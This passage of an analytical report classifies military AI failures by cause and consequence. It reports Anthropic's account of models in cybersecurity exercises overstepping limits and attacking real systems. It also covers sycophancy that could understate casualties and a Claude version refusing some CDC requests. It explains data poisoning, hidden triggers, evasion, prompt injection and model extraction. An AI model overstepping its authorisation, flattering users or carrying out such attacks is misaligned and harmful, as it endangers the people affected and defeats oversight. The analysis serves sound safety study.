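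The boundary between specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation is not always clear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate goal misgeneralisation with software that earns rewards for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine" and then performs poorly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics. They treat the goal as correct. But if the army wanted the software to follow doctrine only as a means of winning, the goal was wrong from the start, and the example belongs under specification gaming. They say researchers have observed both faults in experiments with leading AI models. Their military examples are hypothetical, so there is much less evidence for these faults than for distribution shift.

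### Invented and agreeable answers

A language model learns from a large body of text to continue a passage in a likely way, so its output can be plausible but made up. Engineers call this hallucination. Suppose a planner asks how many tonnes a bridge can carry, and the files do not contain the figure. The model may still answer "sixty tonnes" because that is a likely continuation. If the answer has the same tone as a figure from an engineer's report, the planner may send tanks across. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports such errors in US trials of targeting aids.

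Speed makes technical failures harder to catch. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times as fast per plan. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to ThreatBeat's summary of a Breaking Defense report (2025). If an officer needs five minutes to check whether a plan is feasible, checking all ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write their own. A commander would need to know how many plans were faulty to decide whether the tools save time, but the summary does not give that number.

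Language models can also be *sycophantic*, which means they tell users what the users seem to want to hear. Developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Sycophancy is therefore a kind of specification failure, in which the model is trained for approval instead of accuracy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model might play down an estimate of civilian casualties if an accurate one would complicate the mission.

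An investigator can identify an invented statement by looking for its source document and finding none. A sycophantic answer may cite real documents, so the investigator has to ask the question again with the user's preference removed or reversed. If the model consistently estimates about 5 civilian deaths for an officer who has argued for the strike and about 15 for one who has argued against it, the preference has affected the estimate. Investigators would have to repeat the comparison many times, since language models often give slightly different answers to the same question.

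A model's stated confidence may be unreliable. The National Academies observed that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, gave less reliable probabilities after the company added safety guardrails.

### Tasks pursued past their limits

General-purpose models increasingly work as agents, programs that take many steps on their own towards a goal. A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes four incidents in which several of its models kept going after they should have stopped and broke into real organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software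 in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the cause and thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote.

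Anthropic's new conclusion, drawn mainly from experiments, was that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been reckless about harm. Investigators restarted the models from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of the model, without the preceding work, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

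Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When investigators added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The two models had therefore done similar damage for partly different reasons, which investigators could not have identified from the damage alone.

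These incidents are weak evidence about military systems in ordinary use. The models had been told to carry out a cyberattack, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic found no evidence that the models tried to conceal anything or had a goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated repeat of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures to the real world.

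The case shows how hard it can be to assign a failure to a single cause. The internet connection was open, the instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and the models acted recklessly. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but also that the models should behave well when isolation fails. Classifying the incidents under one cause would therefore leave out something important. Anthropic also searched its training data and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, so even a developer with full access to a model may be able to identify a fault without knowing its origin.

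### Attacks on models and their data

Some failures happen only when someone attacks the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the main types of attack. It classifies them partly by whether they happen in training or in use, and partly by the attacker's goal. That goal may be to compromise availability, integrity or confidentiality, as in Puscas's taxonomy, or to get round the restrictions on a system's use. It does not cover accidental flaws such as ordinary inaccuracy.

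| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the system does | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | False or altered training data | Learns a pattern that the attacker chose | Altered records in a stored copy of the data; a model trained without them behaves normally |
| Backdoor poisoning | Poisoned training data and, later, an input with a trigger | Works normally until the trigger appears | A feature that all the failed inputs share; the failures stop when investigators remove it |
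| Evasion | A deceptive input, such as a pattern on a vehicle | Gives that input the wrong label | The altered object; a correct label once the alteration is gone |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions inside a document or web page | Follows them as if its user had written them | The instructions in the stored text; a normal answer without them |
| Model or data extraction | Questions designed to reveal secrets | Answers, and gives away details of the model or its training data | Unusual patterns in the record of questions |

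**Poisoned training data.** Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

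With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents contained 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent.

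Earlier work had used shares such as 0.1 per cent. For the same model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of this length, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The same was true when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

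The figure of 250 should not be applied directly to military systems. Gibberish is simple to teach, and a user would notice it sooner than a slightly wrong list of targets. The largest model in the experiment was small compared with today's leading ones, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the German trigger. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Even so, given the experiment's results, a developer can't assume that a larger dataset will dilute the poison.

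Poisoning is also hard to trace. The Federation of American Scientists notes that military systems combine data from commercial satellites, public sources, contractors and allies, and that it can be extremely difficult to establish which source led to an error.

**Hidden triggers.** A trigger, or backdoor, is difficult to find in advance because the model behaves normally without it. In the language-switching tests, even a phrase that closely resembled the trigger usually had no effect. If a tester knew that the trigger was three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about four years. In practice, the tester would not know the phrase's length, or even whether the trigger was a phrase. The National Academies consider testing for every trigger intractable. They recommend keeping attackers away from the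 data and running a separate monitor to detect drops in performance. Testers can then simulate a backdoor attack to check whether the monitor detects it.

**Deceptive inputs.** An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to alter what the system sees. Researchers have, for instance, made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The simplest kind of classifier shows why small alterations can have large effects. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and if the total passes a threshold, the label is "troop carrier". Take a picture with a million pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and change every pixel by 0.001, which is too little to see. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by about

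√1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01.

If an attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel in the direction that raises the total, nothing cancels out, and the total moves by

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10.

No pixel has changed by more than before, but the effect is a thousand times as large. Although modern classifiers are more complicated, the calculation helps explain how a system can handle ordinary noise and still fail against a pattern designed to deceive it.

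How often an enemy could do this in war is disputed. The National Academies doubt that attacks requiring free access to a model are practical against fielded systems with normal protection. But they add that a pattern developed on one model sometimes deceives another, so an attacker can develop it on a model that is easier to obtain. Some deception requires no access to any model. For example, an enemy who suspects that the classifier performs badly in snow could use white paint. Engineers can train a model on deceptive examples to make it more robust, but the National Academies found that such defences work only against known attacks and often seem to reduce ordinary performance.

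An enemy can also overload a system with inputs without altering any of them. The Federation of American Scientists describes flooding an analysis system with misleading or worthless reports so that it ranks the important ones too low. An investigator would then find a sudden rise in the volume of reports but no altered images.

**Instructions hidden in documents.** A language model receives its user's request and the documents it is to work on as a single stretch of text, and it cannot always distinguish instructions from material. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in the documents. For example, if an intelligence cell uses a model to summarise captured papers, the enemy could plant a page that tells AI systems to leave out any mention of a certain bridge. The summary may still read well, and an analyst would have to read the originals to notice the omission.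 If the model can also search files or send messages, planted text may cause it to disclose information too. The attack is fairly easy to confirm if the army has stored the documents, because investigators can remove the suspicious passage and run the request again.

**Theft of a model or its data.** Unlike the other attacks, theft may leave the system working correctly while exposing secret information. An attacker who asks a model enough well-chosen questions can learn about its internal workings or recover some of its training data. In a military system, those data might show what its sensors can detect. A copy of the model would also give the enemy the weights in the calculation above and a way to test deceptive patterns before using them. The first visible sign of a theft may therefore be a successful evasion attack months later, and an investigator who examines only that attack will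 miss the theft that preceded it.

Military AI systems are also vulnerable to ordinary hacking. The National Academies say that familiar weaknesses, such as software and network flaws or disloyal insiders, often matter more than the new kinds of attack. For example, an intruder who can edit a list of targets does not need to deceive the model that produces it.

### Loss of computing, power and communications

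A sound model with clean data still fails if the force using it cannot connect to it. Many military systems run partly on commercial cloud services, which need electricity and a working network. The Federation of American Scientists observes that a cyberattack on a power grid could disable surveillance software without the attacker accessing the software itself.

Physical attacks on data centres were a theoretical risk until the war with Iran. On 1 March 2026, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS confirmed the damage and warned that recovery would be slow. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* describes structural damage and disrupted power, and cites the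 Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, treats the strikes as a reminder that the cloud depends on buildings in specific places.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the standard recovery plans failed because they relied on backups within the region. Customers were responsible for keeping copies outside it.

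In July, Iran said that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). By September, AWS was unable to restore its Bahrain facility and one of its zones in the Emirates (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Some customers' data could not be recovered (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). A military customer could still be without its data after service returned. If it lost its training data and logs, it would also lose the evidence it needed to investigate other failures.

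The strikes interrupted banking, payments, food delivery and other services, but they have not been shown to have disabled any military AI. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but does not report whether the attacks affected its operations.

A complete outage is the easiest technical failure to identify, because the system stops producing output and there may be visible physical damage. A partial outage can be harder to spot because the force still gets an output. If a drone loses its satellite navigation or its link to an operator, it may fall back on its own software, which may be less reliable in those conditions. A headquarters that loses its connection may keep working from an outdated map. Investigators have to compare the timing of the output with the network logs to find out that it came from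 a degraded system. If a supplier deliberately cuts off a service in a dispute, the effect on the user is the same, but the cause is institutional.

### Accidents and attacks

Engineers can estimate how often an accidental failure will occur by testing the system. If the classifier mislabels 2 per cent of lorries in trials, and conditions in use match the trials, an army that photographs 10,000 lorries can expect about 200 wrong labels and assign enough people to check for them. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.1 per cent for 3,000 trials.

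This reasoning works only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions of use, and an attacker can make sure they are not. A classifier with a backdoor could pass 3,000 trials, or 3 million, and then fail on every vehicle that carries the trigger. The attacker also chooses when to use the trigger, and will probably do so when the failure would do the most damage.

Backup plans have the same weakness. Suppose accidents disable each of three data centres in one year out of 100, independently of one another. The chance of losing at least two in the same year is

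3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about once in 3,400 years. An enemy with enough drones can hit two on the same morning. The chance of losing both is then close to the chance that the enemy decides to attack.

Whether a classification should separate accidents from attacks depends on its purpose. The National Academies define "AI corruption" as deliberate or unintentional, which includes both heavy rain on a sensor and a break-in to a server. That suits a tester who wants to know whether a system works in realistic conditions. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks, which suits a security team. The cause axis should record the technical weakness and the intent separately. Snow and white paint applied by an enemy expose the same weakness in the classifier, and better training pictures may help with both, but only the paint should lead the army to investigate how the enemy learned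 of the weakness and what else it knows.

Intent is often hard to establish. A mislabelled training picture looks the same whether a tired contractor or a saboteur labelled it. Timing may offer a clue. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has planted a backdoor in a warning system, and a 90 per cent chance that the enemy would use it on the day of an assault. Accidental failures happen on one day in 100. The system fails on the day of an assault. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the failure was an attack is

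(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 83 per cent.

Accidents are probably more common in battle than on a quiet day, because smoke, jamming and unusual movements all produce distribution shift. The figure above does not account for this. If the chance of an accidental failure during an assault is 20 per cent, the same calculation gives 19 per cent. An investigator whose only evidence is the timing should record the intent as unknown.

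## Human and institutional causes of failure

An AI system can contribute to a failure even when its model, data and network are sound, because people have to act on its output. An intelligence officer may accept a wrong label or reject a right one. Other people decided earlier which software to buy, how to test it and how long a check may take. Most taxonomies therefore list people and organisations as causes of failure alongside technical flaws. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, counts weaknesses in institutions and "human-machine teams" as vulnerabilities.

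A list that omits human causes of failure also omits many of the remedies. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 4 per cent of lorries as targets, and the officer checking its output misses a quarter of those errors. Then 0.04 × 0.25 = 1 per cent of lorries stay on the target list by mistake. Halving either rate would halve that figure, but an army that lists only technical causes will look only for ways to improve the classifier.

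Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes rely on it too much. The calculation gives no reason to rank people above technology as a source of risk. An officer with a minute per target could do little with a program that is wrong three times out of four, as the Air Force's experimental missile finder was.

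### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the officer approves a strike on a lorry because the software classifies it as a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

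*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested both tendencies in a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

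Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed team member. The survey described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer, and Horowitz and Kahn measured how often they did.

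They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because beginners often overestimate what they understand. The estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from the AI followed that pattern:

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (had heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (score on two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
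| Experience (had programmed or used AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall, because the estimates for experts rest on few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. The table also shows reliance, which is broader than automation bias because it includes participants who rightly changed a wrong answer after good advice.

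A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those rates include rounds in which nobody could make this mistake because the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

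Cadets did no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that they rejected it in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce aversion. The conclusion is plausible, but these two figures may be too high. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, each cadet played five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives

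236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 rounds,

almost exactly the 516 that they analysed. They therefore seem to have kept the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right the first time and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

The experiment cannot show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the cadets were volunteers and took the survey in 2025, when AI was much more familiar than when the public took it in 2022. The experiment also did not test errors of omission. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed what training could achieve.

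Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a program mislabels 10 lorries in every 100 and a wary officer catches 8 of them. An improved version mislabels only 2, but the officer has come to expect correct labels and catches neither. Two wrong labels get through in both cases, even though the improved program makes fewer mistakes.

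### Loss of skill

An officer with automation bias could find the error but does not look hard enough. After years of approving the software's labels, the same officer may no longer be able to tell a snow-covered lorry from a troop carrier. This loss of skill, or *deskilling*, often stays hidden until the software fails or the network goes down. An investigator can check for it by asking staff to do the task with the software switched off. Extra checking time would help an officer with automation bias, but one who has lost the skill needs regular practice without the software.

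There is much less evidence on deskilling than on automation bias, partly because deskilling develops slowly. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey, far too short a time to lose a skill. Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. Deskilling could get worse over the same period, because an officer who spends more time with the software may spend less time identifying vehicles unaided.

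### Software designed without its users

Some failures that look like operator error begin years earlier, when an armed force buys the software. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines the effects of giving military users little say in the software's design. Contractors often follow a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements first and then design, build and test the system in sequence. Users usually see it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Yet according to one study of military aviation accidents that Ding cites, 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety come at the concept stage.

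Ding describes three ways this process leads to accidents. Designers may produce a confusing display because they do not know what operators need under stress. They may also fail to foresee how operators will use the system. In 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its tracking had become less precise because the computer had run for so long without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to keep the computer on that long. Finally, users may discover and report a hazard during late tests, when it is too late to change the design.

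### How far back to look for a cause

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, arguing that the crew rejected a correct output. That label fits only if the crew saw the right information and disbelieved it. Ding presents evidence that they may never have seen it. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and attached its old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have found a descending aircraft.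 Others think the crew mistook the airliner's decreasing distance for a decreasing altitude.

The display made such mistakes more likely because it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never names RCA.

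During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. These incidents made up 3 of the system's 12 engagements in the war. The crews were fairly inexperienced and relied too heavily on the automated output, which suggests automation bias. The system was also poor at recognising friendly aircraft, a problem that had already appeared in exercises. Testers had found that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in the crews' training.

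| How far back the analyst looks | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minutes before firing | Crew misread or rejected correct data | Crews relied too much on automation | Training and clearer procedures |
| The system in use | Confusing track numbers, no indicator of climb or descent | Poor recognition of friendly aircraft | Changes to software and displays |
| Testing | Trials with predictable threats | Known faults left uncorrected | Realistic trials, with power to delay fielding |
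| Design and purchase | Little discussion with users | User feedback only near the end | Users involved from the start |

All four labels can apply to the same accident, but they lead to different responses. Training would probably have helped the Patriot crews only a little, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A Pentagon task force nevertheless recommended giving operators more control. Ding prefers to look at earlier causes because a better design would have spared the crews a decision they were badly placed to make.

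His evidence shows that poor acquisition can lead to accidents, but not how much it raises their frequency. He studied three American accidents and one success, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which an Air Force team with close links to its users repaired overloaded planning software within 12 hours. To estimate the increase, he would also need to count the systems that contractors built by the waterfall method and that never had a serious accident.

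An analyst who traces an accident back far enough could blame the laws on defence contracts or the politicians who passed them. A database of accidents should therefore record the immediate cause, the earliest cause that the evidence supports, and where the investigation stopped. Otherwise, a country whose investigators stop at the crew will seem to have worse crews than one whose investigators also question the contractor.

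### Easy tests and pressure for speed

An official audit found many limitations in the tests of Aegis. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that a test was about to begin because other aircraft left. The tests showed whether crews could respond to an attack they expected, but the crew of the Vincennes had to identify an unexpected aircraft.

Militaries sometimes proceed with a system even after tests find a fault. Auditors reported that the Army went ahead with production of an earlier version of the Patriot despite "major problems" in its test results. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the system for decades, said that one early control panel was so sensitive that an insect could change its settings. The Army fielded the panel because it had already spent the money.

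Measuring success by speed of adoption adds to this pressure. If a programme office reports each month how many units have its software, a winter trial will lower the next figure, but the errors it prevents will not be reported. Measures of performance can also leave out errors. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to make targeting 100 times faster. Twenty people did work comparable to that of a cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. That is an impressive reduction in staff, but a commander would also want to know the error rate, because the smaller team has far fewer people to notice a mistake.

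### Dependence on a supplier

A force can also lose a working system through a dispute with the company that makes it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

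On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon later gave its departments 180 days to remove the products. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out these events and both sides' arguments.

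Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's security argument in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to terms of use that were stricter than the law. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested in negotiations that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception, which would be of little use to a commander under attack.

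Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

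The technical evidence supports Anthropic on remote control, but Michael's worry about hidden behaviour has some basis. Testers cannot find every backdoor, and the Pentagon relies on the company for each new model. A supplier's choices can also obstruct a customer without any sabotage. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The government faces the same worry with every supplier of large models.

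The courts have disagreed, in cases under different laws. On 27 August the District Court ruled for Anthropic. It noted that the government had largely dropped its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The government's only remaining reason was a lack of trust, based mainly on the company's public criticism. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and misapplied a law about sabotage by adversaries. It also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and that the day after the designation Michael had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

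On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a separate exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

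On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

Classified by cause, the loss of Claude belongs under dependence on a supplier, whichever side was right. That category has to cover decisions by the customer as well as the company, since here the government ended the service. A headquarters that had built its work around Claude would have needed another model that it had already tested on its own tasks, and staff who knew where that model tended to go wrong. A second data centre, which might help after a drone strike, would not have helped here.

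## Which military capabilities fail, and how

The consequence axis leaves out the cause of a failure, so an analyst can often classify a failure on this axis while investigators are still arguing about its cause. The analyst needs a list of capabilities and a list of the ways any of them can fail.

### Six capabilities

There are already several lists of what armed forces do. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists 18 tasks that come before a force selects and attacks a target. Eight belong to command and control, such as estimating collateral damage; seven to information management, such as combining data from different sensors; two to logistics; and one to training. The list excludes the use of weapons and covers only defensive cyber operations. US joint doctrine, which all the American services share, instead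 names seven functions: command and control, information, intelligence, fires (the use of weapons against targets), movement and manoeuvre, protection, and sustainment. It includes the use of weapons but has no separate heading for cyber operations or nuclear warning.

Merging the tasks in which similar errors do similar harm, and adding the missing ones, gives six capabilities:

- **intelligence and target identification:** finding out what is there, and telling military objects from civilian ones;
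- **decision support:** comparing courses of action and recommending one;
- **weapons:** bringing a munition to the right target, or holding it back;
- **cyber operations:** defending one's own networks and entering the enemy's;
- **logistics and maintenance:** keeping people and equipment supplied, in repair and in the right place;
- **nuclear warning and command:** detecting a nuclear attack and controlling nuclear forces.

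Some of these choices are debatable. Training has no heading of its own because a bad simulator does its damage later, when officers who learned on it misjudge something, so it is treated as a cause of failure in another capability. The other headings cover movement and protection, although a navy might want a separate line for missile defence. Nuclear warning uses much the same sensors and software as other intelligence work, but it has its own line because the possible harm is much greater and there is far less time to correct a mistake.

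A list of capabilities also stays current longer than a list of AI uses. In 2023, Grand-Clément listed combining intelligence from land, air, sea, space and cyberspace among the advances that experts expected by 2035. Maven was already combining many kinds of intelligence in the war with Iran in 2026, but the task of analysing intelligence had not changed.

### Five ways to fail

Each of the six can fail in five ways. The examples here come from target identification.

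| Way of failing | Example | What the staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | The software is down | Work by hand, or wait |
| Late | A list of missile launchers arrives after they have driven away | Discard it, if they check the time |
| Wrong and noticed | An analyst sees that a "launcher" is a milk tanker | Correct the label |
| Wrong and unnoticed | Nobody sees that it is a milk tanker | Nothing, until the harm appears |
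| Acts beyond its limits | Software that should only propose targets sends one straight to a gun battery | Stop it, if they can do so in time |

An error should count as noticed only if someone who can stop the action learns of it in time. A late output is often no worse than a missing one, but staff who expect it any minute may put off doing the work by hand. If they use the late output as though it were current, it becomes an unnoticed error.

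An unnoticed error is usually worse than an outage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US forces struck 1,000 or more targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven. Without the software, they would presumably have struck about 100, and the other 900 would have waited. If Maven instead worked all day, but 1 per cent of its targets were civilian sites and nobody noticed, there would be about ten strikes on civilian sites. Commanders could not undo those strikes, whereas after an outage they could still hit most of the 900 remaining targets the next day, although some launchers would have moved or fired by then.

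More generally, an unnoticed error does more damage than an outage whenever acting on the wrong output leaves the force worse off than its fallback would. The damage also accumulates:

wrong actions = actions per day × error rate × days until someone notices.

At the same hypothetical error rate of 1%, 130 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days would have been civilian sites. An outage is obvious immediately, so someone starts repairing it.

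The rule that a wrong answer does more harm than a stoppage fails where no fallback exists. If the software that controls a ship's missile defence stops when a missile is ten seconds away, the crew may lose the ship, and a wrong answer could hardly do more harm. The rule also fails when the error is small. Misdirecting one photograph does a depot less harm than losing its whole filing system for a week.

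The six capabilities differ in which failure matters most, how soon it shows, and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Capability | Failure that usually matters most | When it shows | Can the force undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and target identification | Wrong and unnoticed | Often only after a strike, sometimes never | Until the strike |
| Decision support | Wrong and unnoticed | From seconds to months | Until someone acts on the advice |
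| Weapons | Wrong or beyond limits, with nobody able to intervene | Within seconds | No |
| Cyber operations | Unnoticed in defence, beyond limits in attack | From minutes to months | Often, but not the loss of secrets |
| Logistics and maintenance | Wrong and unnoticed | From days to months | Usually, given time and stocks |
| Nuclear warning and command | Differs by function | From minutes to years | Differs by function |

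### Intelligence and target identification

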